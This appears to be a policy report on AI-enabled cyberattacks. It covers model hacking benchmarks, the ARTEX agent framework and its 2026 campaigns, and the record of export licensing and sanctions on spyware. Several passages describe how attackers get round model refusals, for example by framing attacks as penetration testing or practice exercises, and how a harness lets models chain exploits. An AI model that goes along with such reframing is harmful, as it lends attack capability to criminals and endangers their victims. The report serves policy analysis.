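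XBOW's mid-2026 tests also show how much hacking skill can come from general progress. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 missed only 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without a target's source code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW has a commercial interest in persuading companies that attackers' tools are improving fast, but AISI's results on cheap models also suggest this, and AISI doesn't sell penetration tests.

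### What post-training adds

To find out how dangerous someone could make its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as good at hacking as possible, using reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed general model that OpenAI had placed below its own threshold for "High" hacking capability.

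OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result because it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss. The experiment is also out of date, since developers can now start from far stronger open models. It does show that a skilled team with plenty of computing power couldn't train gpt-oss to outperform a better general-purpose model.

Post-training seems to help small models more, at least on narrow tasks. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, a Cisco study, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on drafting exploits for publicly known flaws. They gave the models between one and five kinds of information about each flaw, from a short description up to security advisories and related code. They then fine-tuned an open model with eight billion parameters on cleaned-up public examples. The quality of its exploits improved by more than 42.5%, and it rivalled some closed models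 once the researchers added a simple step to reject poor drafts.

The 42.5% figure refers to scores that another AI model gave the drafts on eight criteria, including correctness and reproducibility, not to how many exploits worked. If the improvement is relative, as such figures usually are, a model that scored 40 out of 100 would rise to 57. The test also used flaws that somebody had already found and described, so it provides little evidence that the model can find zero-days.

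AI judges can be badly wrong about harm. In a separate experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an AI judge decided that 40% of 225 attempts to get harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded. One of the researchers read the answers it had counted as successes and found nothing an attacker could use. The judge had often mistaken a well-structured refusal for compliance. Cisco's judge was grading exploits, which is a different task, but running the exploits against test machines would have been more convincing.

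The Cisco study also measured refusals, which post-training can remove. In its early tests, o3 refused about 40% of requests for exploits and GPT-5 refused more than 82%. The newer GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after minor changes to the prompts. An attacker would gain little by removing refusals from a model that rarely refuses. But the later GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test, which gives a maker whose customers want such answers a much better reason to post-train an open model.

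Published results from small makers don't suggest a large advantage in skill either. Three general models came close to Cogent's VR-1 in Cogent's own harness, and bebrws's first three versions did worse than the base model. GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable specialised model described so far, came from OpenAI, not from a start-up working on a free base model. Post-training can clearly matter, but it seems to matter most when the maker has an excellent base model or wants a small model to do a narrow job cheaply.

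### What the harness adds

The small model that Riegler and colleagues tested with and without a harness had 1.2 billion parameters, few enough to run on a home computer. Its harness was a pipeline of conventional security software. One part searched code for suspicious patterns, another supplied a collection of hand-written exploits, and a third ran the program and checked whether it crashed in a way that indicated a flaw. The full pipeline found all nine planted flaws. Without the hand-written parts, the model triggered none, though it identified the right line of code for two.

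The result is striking, but the test was small, with only nine planted flaws in one program. The two scores also don't show how many flaws the hand-written parts would have found without an AI model. If those parts would have found most of them, the experiment is better evidence of what conventional security tools can do than of how much a harness helps a model.

Broader evidence comes from work on AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses. According to Riegler and colleagues, its developers compared publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, keeping the model the same, and success rates ranged from about 20% to 80%. With an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox.

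That search used 192 chips for seven days, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $65,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a successful criminal group.

Letting agents share their findings can help too. Johnson describes an experiment in which Anthropic set teams of agents to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. Agents that coordinated found almost 13 times as many (266) using about four times as many tokens (27 million).

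A simple calculation shows why it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like AISI's simulation, and the model succeeds at each step with probability p. Without retries, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². If the harness detects each failure and lets the model retry once, the probability rises to (1 − (1 − p)²)³².

| Chance of success at each step | Whole attack, no second attempts | Whole attack, one second attempt per step |
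|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.01% | 13% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

With the harness, replacing the 75% model with the 90% model raises the chance of a complete attack from 13% to 72%. Without the harness, the same replacement raises it by only about three percentage points. The better model and the harness therefore make each other more valuable, which may be what Ziegler means when he talks about cheap models crossing a threshold.

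The calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a real model often fails twice for the same reason and every failure gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. But it shows how testing could mislead a regulator, who would see the 90% model finish about one attack in 30 in a basic harness and might approve it.

### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

OALABS describes a hacker with limited skill who gave general models vague instructions and broke into at least 14 companies. By autumn 2026, attackers could download free harnesses that automated much of the work of instructing models.

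The best-known tool is ARTEX. A user gives it a target and an objective. One agent plans the next step, others carry it out, and they all record what they learn in a shared map of the target. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Analysis of attacker-controlled copies found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes their popularity to their ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

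According to the FBI, a developer with the username Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Criminals were already using ARTEX by September, when it won a contest that the Chinese technology company Baidu held for attacking agents.

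The developer withdrew ARTEX's code on 8 October, after security companies linked it to attacks on South Korean banks. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026), the developer said ARTEX was meant to help organisations test their own security. The developer also opposed illegal use and denied responsibility for it.

The withdrawal came much too late to stop ARTEX from spreading. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies by then. That number looks high, because projects usually collect more "stars", the bookmarks GitHub users give them, than copies, and the FBI estimates that ARTEX had 1,500 to 2,000 stars. But even a tenth as many copies would have been enough to keep it in circulation. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is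 Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still giving ARTEX away in November, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook likewise discontinued the open version of a similar harness, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but independent copies stayed online, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). A harness is even harder to recall than a model's weights, because it is a much smaller file and needs no special chips.

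#### How large the attacks were

Security companies and governments have described several campaigns.

| Target | Harness | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| South Korean banks, from September | ARTEX, alongside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code | At least nine banks targeted, personal data of about 67,000 people taken |
| Organisations worldwide, October | ARTEX | More than 200 targeted in 11 days, deeper intrusions confirmed at nine |
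| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company | ARTEX | More than 2,250 customer accounts affected or targeted |
| Various organisations, August to September | Cairn | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations |

The first case most closely resembles that of the hacker with 14 victims. According to AsiaOne, the security company CrowdStrike said the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China.

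A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda ran the worldwide campaign. The number of deeper intrusions reported in The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) comes to less than 5% of the targets. That would be a poor result for a human team working on each target by hand, but failures matter less to an automated attacker because each attempt takes little human effort.

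According to Arghire's *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (2026), Microsoft linked the ConnectWise campaign to another China-linked group, Storm-0940, which targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. The FBI's alert says that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version of the alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), six days later, says it led only to "attempted sign-ins". Those attempts may have failed, so the true number of victims could be far smaller.

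Palo Alto Networks counted the operations that used Cairn, another free harness, and attributed them to Chinese-speaking hackers. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) collects this and similar reports. The campaigns in these reports can't be reliably added together, because security companies use different names for the same groups and may count some of the same victims.

In early December the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers with suspected ties to China had used ARTEX against sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The officials have not publicly proved the link to China.

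#### What governments found

On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a guide to harnesses like ARTEX, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. The guide, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), names five: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. The agency had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no total. It says the harnesses let attackers work faster and go after more organisations, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

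European agencies issued similar warnings in the same fortnight:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).
- Italy's agency described attackers using DeepSeek Harness with an add-on that presents attacks to the model as practice exercises. One agent coordinated five others, and together they compromised large numbers of systems within hours, as Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports.
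- Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's information security agency, warned of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous hacking becomes available at bargain prices.

The Swiss success rate of four in five shouldn't be compared with Vapor Panda's 5%. Investigators are much more likely to confirm that an attacker used an AI agent if the attack succeeded, because failed attempts may never be investigated.

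Most of CISA's advice repeats what the Five Eyes agencies said in June about patching, access and exposed systems, but some of it responds to the speed of the new attacks. CISA wants organisations to watch for sudden bursts of activity and to name people in advance who may take tested emergency measures without waiting for approval. The FBI says some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. If attacks start at random times, an organisation staffed only from nine to five on weekdays would have nobody present at any point during about two-thirds of three-hour attacks.

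John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that automated attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity, which may make them easier to detect. That may not matter to a thief who needs only a few minutes with a customer database.

It is harder to say how much of the recent rise in attacks AI has caused. Companies that respond to break-ins reported 30% to 100% more of them in November than a year before, according to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). But Sabin also describes an attack that infected about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without AI. Most of the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, though Amazon reports that hackers using Cairn appear to have discovered a zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia.

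### How often a specialised model turns up

Investigators have not named a narrow offensive-security model in any of these reports. The 14-company hacker used Opus and GPT, the suspect in the South Korean case used Claude Code, and the FBI's list for ARTEX contains only general models. In the documented pattern, attackers use a general model in a specialised harness. A law that covered only models post-trained for hacking would not have applied to any of these attacks where the model is known.

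Victims' records rarely identify the model an attacker used. The FBI's evidence is stronger because it comes partly from copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled, where analysts could see which models were in use.

The evidence is still biased towards careless attackers. Someone who leaves a control panel open to the internet is easier to study than an intelligence agency running a private model on its own machines. From the lack of documented cases, we can therefore infer quite a lot about ordinary criminals but very little about private deliveries to governments. Investigators might also record a modified copy of DeepSeek or Kimi under the name of the original.

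General models appeal to criminals because they are cheap, good enough and already running on somebody else's computers. Attackers can also avoid paying for them by stealing access. Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal the credentials that companies use to access AI models, then using the stolen access to look for more credentials. A lab that checks the account behind such an attack will find a genuine customer who has passed its vetting. It can block the account, but the hackers may have others.

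Criminals could turn to specialised models if general ones start refusing more requests. DeepSeek's models are popular partly because they rarely refuse requests, and better safeguards on its hosted service would make a modified copy more attractive. Ian Gray of the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums are already asking for "uncensored" models to run with the new harnesses, and for tutors to teach them how.

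Gray expects the next step to be hosted services that charge by use and handle the technical work for the buyer. The operator of such a service would have a good reason to post-train its own model, because it could spread the cost over many customers. It would also need servers and a way to take payment, which would give the police more leads than thousands of anonymous copies of ARTEX.

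## What export licensing did to the intrusion-software trade

Private deliveries of hacking models to governments leave little evidence, but governments have been buying other hacking tools from private companies since at least the early 2010s. The EU has required licences to export such tools since the end of 2014, and the United States adopted its own rule in 2021. The record of the spyware trade and security research in those years is the best available guide to whether licensing can restrain sellers without hurting defenders.

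### The 2013 amendment

In the early 2010s, security researchers repeatedly found signs that repressive governments were using European spyware. According to Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), they linked FinFisher, which Gamma International sold at the time, to Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar. Ethiopia used FinFisher and a rival product from the Italian company Hacking Team against journalists and opposition members abroad. The United Arab Emirates used both against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year prison sentence. Gamma denied that the products identified in 2013 were from the FinFisher line.

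Export law barely affected spyware sales because the Wassenaar list had no entry for spyware. Anderson notes in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that Britain controlled at least one such product because it contained encryption. Britain and France then proposed new entries, which Wassenaar's members adopted in December 2013.

People involved in the drafting said they had left spyware itself uncontrolled so that researchers and antivirus companies could keep exchanging samples. Privacy International reported this explanation in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* but was still unsure about commercial penetration-testing products.

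Other specialists thought the wording would cover much more than the drafters intended. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, argued that the definition of intrusion software described common programming techniques. Part of the definition is changing the path a program takes as it runs. Microsoft's Detours library does this, but programmers use it to patch and monitor their own systems. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by altering Windows in a similar way.

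Bratus and colleagues also objected to controlling the tools that generate exploits, even if exploits themselves were exempt, because researchers need to exchange those tools. They were especially worried about the effect on automatic exploit generation, in which software writes exploits to show which flaws most need fixing. AI models now also write exploits for this purpose.

One proposal was to control "exfiltration software" instead of intrusion software, meaning software that secretly sends data out of a device or network without permission. This definition would fit spyware well, but it would probably miss a model that writes exploits for sabotage, since neither the model nor the exploit needs to send data out.

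Anderson read the 2013 text much more narrowly and listed BlackICE among the products it did not cover. Metasploit was not covered either, because Wassenaar exempts software generally available to the public. On this reading, the entries covered little beyond professional systems like those of FinFisher and Hacking Team.

### The American dispute

The United States doesn't adopt Wassenaar changes automatically. In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule that seemed to confirm the critics' fears. It explicitly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses, and treated "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities as controlled technology.

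*Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) describes the many objections that companies and researchers sent to BIS. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have to wait for a licence before warning the company. The victim of an attack might need one before sending an infected computer to a foreign specialist. According to SecurityWeek, four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often report flaws to anonymous email addresses, so they can't know the nationality of whoever reads the report.

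BIS tried to reassure the critics by answering 32 frequently asked questions, but the answers drew more objections. Some of the critics wanted controls on spyware, including Human Rights Watch and Anderson, who submitted joint comments with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

BIS withdrew the draft that July, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019). In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised that the United States would not implement the intrusion-software entries and would ask Wassenaar to delete them. All 41 members at the time had to agree to any change, and in December 2016 they accepted only minor edits. A year later, American negotiators won the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, but the entries stayed.

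BIS still left the intrusion-software entries out when it updated its control list in October 2018. It didn't add them until October 2021, nearly eight years after Wassenaar had agreed to them, and it paired them with License Exception ACE, which exempts most sales to private customers from licensing.

### How much research the controls stopped

The objections raised in 2015 were mostly predictions, and nobody can check them because BIS withdrew the draft. The best-known case of actual harm is from Japan, which had already adopted the entries. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate phone exploits for prizes. The organiser blamed the legal difficulty of taking exploits across borders under the new controls.

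This is good evidence that unclear rules can deter even a large company with plenty of lawyers, but weak evidence that they do lasting damage. The contest returned to Tokyo in October 2016 with a Japanese sponsor, Trend Micro, more than a year before Wassenaar agreed the exemptions.

Europe provides a broader test, since researchers there worked under the original wording for about three years. If that wording had made ordinary research unlawful in practice, there should be cases of officials blocking bug reports or prosecuting the people who sent them. Two years in, Erka Koivunen of the Finnish security company F-Secure told SecurityWeek that there was a fear researchers would be unable to collaborate or publish, but that it was unclear whether the fear was unfounded.

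There is little evidence that the 2013 wording caused serious harm, although some harm would leave no trace, such as a researcher deciding not to consult a colleague abroad. The 2017 exemptions removed some of the most plausible ways for serious harm to happen. The American draft went further than the Wassenaar text, so Europe's experience doesn't show that the American draft would have been harmless.

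### Hacking Team

Italy began restricting Hacking Team before the EU rules took effect. In March 2014 Privacy International sent the Italian authorities evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's spyware. The economic ministry responded with a catch-all order that required a licence for every export. Hacking Team turned to its contacts in the government and security agencies and warned that the order could destroy it, according to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*.

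The restriction lasted only from October 2014 to April 2015, according to Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team’s global export license*. By April the EU's new controls were in force, and the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence, which let it export without approval for each sale as long as it reported the destinations. The company therefore had more freedom under these controls than under the order they replaced.

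Hacking Team also used the controls to defend its reputation. When Human Rights Watch asked about abuses in Ethiopia, it cited Italian licensing under the Wassenaar Arrangement as evidence that it had done more than any other company to address human rights concerns.

In July 2015 an intruder published a large collection of Hacking Team's internal files, including its customer list. The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Confirm Hacking Team Sells Spyware Repressive Countries* (2015) used the files to document the company's sales to repressive governments. The leak had no apparent effect on the company's licence, and the ministry didn't answer when Privacy International asked whether it was checking individual exports.

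Italy finally revoked Hacking Team's global licence in spring 2016. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. A few months earlier, Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, had been tortured and murdered in Cairo, which badly damaged Italy's relations with Egypt, a Hacking Team customer. Privacy International noted that the real reason for the revocation was unknown. If the murder was the reason, Italy was using export licensing for foreign policy, and complaints about Hacking Team's customers had mattered much less.

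Hacking Team now needed separate approval for sales to 46 countries, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Sales within the EU needed no permission, and the company said it expected to get approvals for sales outside it. Kaspersky (2025) found evidence linking the company's successor, Memento Labs, to new espionage attacks, so the business survived in some form.

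The catch-all order is the best evidence that licensing can hurt a seller. Hacking Team had reason to exaggerate the danger, but it is unlikely to have lobbied so hard against a formality. In its one documented retreat from an abusive customer, the company cancelled its contract with Sudan because of enquiries by UN investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur, not because of licensing.

### FinFisher

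German prosecutors say that in January 2015, the first month of the new EU controls, FinFisher signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey's intelligence service. The company allegedly never applied for a German export licence and tried to hide the deal by routing the technology through a company its executives had set up in Bulgaria, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany prosecutor indicted FinFisher managers*. AP's *German prosecutors charge four over violating trade act to sell spyware* (2023) reports that in 2017 a fake website aimed at the Turkish opposition offered the company's FinSpy software for download.

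German prosecutors searched 15 properties and, in May 2023, charged four former FinFisher executives with violating dual-use export controls. The company had declared insolvency the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023).

If the allegations are true, the licence requirement did not stop the sale but made it a crime. Prosecutors could charge the executives with exporting without a licence and did not have to prove that the executives had helped Turkey violate anyone's rights. The investigation may also have contributed to the insolvency, though the order of events doesn't prove it. The charges came more than eight years after the contract, and Turkey could have used the software long before then.

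### What licensing officials approve

In a more recent Bulgarian case, the exporter did apply for licences. Circles, a company affiliated with the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, sells systems for intercepting calls and tracking phones. Human Rights Watch's *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) examined licences that Bulgarian officials granted Circles between 2018 and 2023, covering 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The documents don't show whether Circles delivered anything. The Bulgarian government says it has a zero-tolerance policy on abuses.

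Poland licensed phone-interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used NSO's Pegasus spyware against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies had assessed the human rights risk and found none. EU law requires officials to consider such risks but largely leaves the weighting to them. The European Commission says member states are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, according to Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026).

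Officials across the EU approve nearly all applications to export cyber-surveillance items. The licence and refusal figures below come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Licences refused | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

Licensing may have an effect even if officials refuse few applications. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, and officials may discourage a bad application before the company formally submits it. But the refusal rate leaves out companies that break the law by exporting without applying, as FinFisher allegedly did.

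Of the 320 export licence applications in 2024, 233 concerned phone-interception systems and only 18 concerned intrusion software. The Commission doesn't break refusals down by type of item, so officials could have refused none of the intrusion-software applications or most of them.

The Commission's reporting guidelines also list items and destinations separately, so it is usually impossible to tell which tool went to which country. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that more detail could identify them. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the underlying data. Seven provided it, but France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, did not.

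Israel is outside Wassenaar but follows its lists, and its defence ministry licenses NSO's exports. The ministry could have blocked the sale of Pegasus to any foreign government, but it allowed the spyware to spread widely. Researchers have found strong evidence that Azerbaijan was among the customers. In November 2021, after new American penalties on NSO and months of publicity about Pegasus, the ministry reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for Israeli cyber exports from 102 to 37. It seems to have acted only when the sales became a diplomatic problem.

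### What this means for a rule on models

Licensing lets governments delay or block sales and prosecute sellers who don't apply for a licence. In the Italian and Israeli cases, officials seem to have used that power mainly under outside pressure. Researchers and leakers supplied much of the evidence about who was buying spyware, but they would find it harder to trace the buyers of hacking models. Spyware has to run on the victim's device, where an investigator can find and identify it. A hacking model can stay on its buyer's server, and the exploit it sends doesn't show which model wrote it. A licensing rule for models would therefore need other evidence, such as delivery records that exporters must keep and officials can audit.

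Anderson thought spyware was easier to control than most exports because buyers depend on the seller for updates and technical support. A seller can notice if a system moves to another country, and can stop supporting it. A government that holds a model's weights depends on the seller much less, although the model will become less useful as newer ones overtake it. A seller that hosts the model itself has far more control than a spyware company does, but US export rules probably don't treat hosted access as an export.

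Differences between national authorities would also matter more for models than for intrusion software. FinFisher allegedly needed a Bulgarian company to get round German officials, and Circles moved from Cyprus to Bulgaria. A start-up of five people whose main asset is a file could move even more easily. The EU could reduce the incentive to move by setting common grounds for refusing licences and publishing each country's decisions by item and destination. It could also rule out global licences for hacking models, so officials would have to look at every customer.

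A licence requirement for delivering exploit-writing models to foreign governments, or to companies acting for them, need not repeat the dispute of 2015. The worst documented abuses came from sales to police forces and intelligence agencies, while the researchers were worried about restrictions on bug reports, shared tools and transfers within companies. The requirement would cover those sales and affect few researchers. The American rule of 2021 already makes a similar distinction, but only for some countries. Officials would still have to be willing to refuse licences for sales to customers their own government wants to please.

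## What sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing rules did to commercial spyware

Export licensing relies on officials in the seller's own country, who have often approved sales to governments they wanted to please. From 2021 the United States put pressure on foreign spyware companies by restricting their suppliers, money, executives' travel and sales to American agencies. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, was already suing the best-known of these companies in an American court. Together, the restrictions and the lawsuit seem to have badly weakened one large company, but they did not end the use of its product, and more American investors have since entered the industry.

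| Instrument | What it cuts off | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American goods, software and technology, unless officials grant a licence | Commerce Department and partner agencies |
| Treasury sanctions | Property in the United States and nearly all dealings with Americans | Treasury |
| Visa restrictions | Travel to the United States | State Department |
| Executive Order 14093 | Federal agencies' use of risky spyware | The president |
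| Court injunction | Whatever conduct the judge forbids | The court, or a higher one |

An administration that loses interest can end the first four without asking Congress or a judge.

### NSO and Candiru on the Entity List

NSO Group's Pegasus spyware gives a government customer access to nearly everything on a phone. Some versions are "zero-click", meaning they can infect a phone without its owner tapping anything. Candiru is a smaller and more secretive Israeli firm in the same business. The Commerce Department put both companies on the Entity List on 3 November 2021. According to The Washington Times (2021), the department said it did so because foreign governments had used their spyware against officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers.

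IAPP reported that the listing restricted NSO's access to some American technology and its ability to work with American security vendors and researchers. NSO could still sell Pegasus to foreign governments, and Americans could still buy shares in NSO.

Later that month the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris explored buying NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected. NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified in 2025 that the company had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and was spending about $10 million a month. That October, NSO confirmed that American investors had put in tens of millions of dollars and taken control of the company, which a 2019 buyout had valued at about $1 billion.

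The listing doesn't fully explain this decline. News organisations had published their investigation of Pegasus targets four months earlier, and Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible for its cyber exports in the same month as the listing. Israel probably made that cut partly because of the listing, so much of the damage from the American measure may have come through Israel's export restrictions.

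NSO immediately promised to fight to reverse the decision, according to Arab News, and its new owners are still trying. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* reports that experts see the company's latest transparency report as part of a campaign to get off the list and enter the American market. NSO was still on the list in June 2026. Its continued lobbying for removal suggests that the listing hurts the company.

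Being on the Entity List didn't keep American money out of Candiru. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) reports that the American company Integrity Partners invested in it in early 2025, under its later name, Saito Tech. The report calls this an enforcement gap, but the problem seems to lie in the rule itself, because the Entity List controls exports and buying shares isn't an export. Candiru publishes little about its finances, so outsiders can't tell how much the listing cost it.

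### Sanctions and visa bans on Intellexa

Intellexa, founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells Predator, another spyware product for phones. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. In July 2023 the Commerce Department added four of its companies to the Entity List. They were in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. A group with this structure can move work or contracts to a company that isn't on the list.

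In 2024 the Treasury imposed much harsher sanctions. In March it sanctioned Dilian, one associate and five companies, and in September five more people and another company. Treasury sanctions freeze the targets' American property and forbid Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks often refuse them as customers too, because the banks fear losing access to dollars. Sanctions on a person also still apply when that person moves to another company, unlike an Entity Listing of the old company.

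In February 2024, the State Department added visa restrictions for people involved in misusing commercial spyware or profiting from it, and for their close relatives. It applied them to 13 people that April. American law keeps visa records confidential, so the department didn't name them, and nobody outside the department can check whether any of them changed jobs. A ban probably matters to an engineer with relatives or career plans in the United States and hardly at all to someone who never goes there.

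Intellexa's Predator spyware survived these measures. Its activity fell after the exposure and sanctions of early 2024, according to the security company Recorded Future, which then found new servers within months. In December 2025 Google's threat researchers attributed 15 zero-days since 2021 to Intellexa and warned several hundred people that its customers had targeted them. Some of those attacks predate the sanctions, but Google concluded that Intellexa was still operating and acquiring new exploits.

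At the end of that month the Treasury removed three of the seven people from its list, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If they had, the sanctions worked as sanctions on individuals should, by giving people a reason to leave. The Treasury didn't publish its evidence, so it is also possible that the three were removed because they had good lawyers and a sympathetic administration.

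### The purchasing rule and Paragon

Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that poses significant security or counterintelligence risks to the United States. It also forbids them to use spyware that carries a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments, for example against Americans or to violate human rights. Agencies may consider whether the seller has dealt with the risk, such as by cancelling an abusive customer's contract. A company that hopes to sell to the US government therefore has a reason to be careful about its other customers.

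Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, was well placed to benefit. Its spyware, Graphite, reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps without taking over the whole device, according to *Paragon's Spyware* (2025) by Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that examines victims' phones. Paragon's executive chairman said it sold to "a select group of global democracies", mainly the United States and its allies, as TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers* reported. The company also said it prohibited customers from targeting journalists.

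US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024. A week after the news broke, the government halted work while it checked whether the contract complied with the order, according to Access Now. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) notes that at least 36 civil-society groups raised concerns.

The case against Paragon got stronger in January 2025, when WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Paragon's spyware against about 90 of its users. It also emerged that Italy had been using the spyware to spy on journalists, and Paragon cut Italy off. According to *Can an ‘ethical’ spyware maker justify providing its tech to ICE?* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025), Paragon was the first spyware company to publicly name a customer after such misuse. Bad publicity alone might explain Paragon's decision, but the order also rewards such decisions.

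The government reactivated the ICE contract in August 2025. Access Now notes that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone had finished the review. By July 2026 ICE had bought spyware that can secretly take control of phones, and Senator Gary Peters was demanding an explanation, according to CBS News (*Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*). In August 2026, two other members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate federal use of spyware and other hacking tools, according to Starks (2026, *Lawmakers seek watchdog review of federal hacking of Americans*).

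The order delayed a purchase for ten months and probably gave Paragon one more reason to drop an abusive customer. But the government that wants the tool also decides whether the seller passes the test, and can do so in private, so how strict the rule is depends on the administration applying it.

Paragon has meanwhile done well. The Florida investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought it in late 2024 and merged it with REDLattice, an American defence contractor. Their combined revenue in the year to June 2026 was $267 million, up 29% from the year before (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). That figure includes REDLattice's other work, so it doesn't show how much Graphite earns. The group plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026, in a deal valued at $1.25 billion before new investment (Law360, *Kirkland, White & Case Lead Defense Firm's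 $1.25B SPAC Deal*).

A public company has to disclose more about its business, and its shareholders can press it to change. Access Now has already written to four pension funds that invested in AE Industrial Partners, according to *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026). Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Smalley that Paragon's listing should improve transparency but was a bad sign for efforts to curb the spread of spyware. The listing also gives Paragon a new way to raise money for acquisitions.

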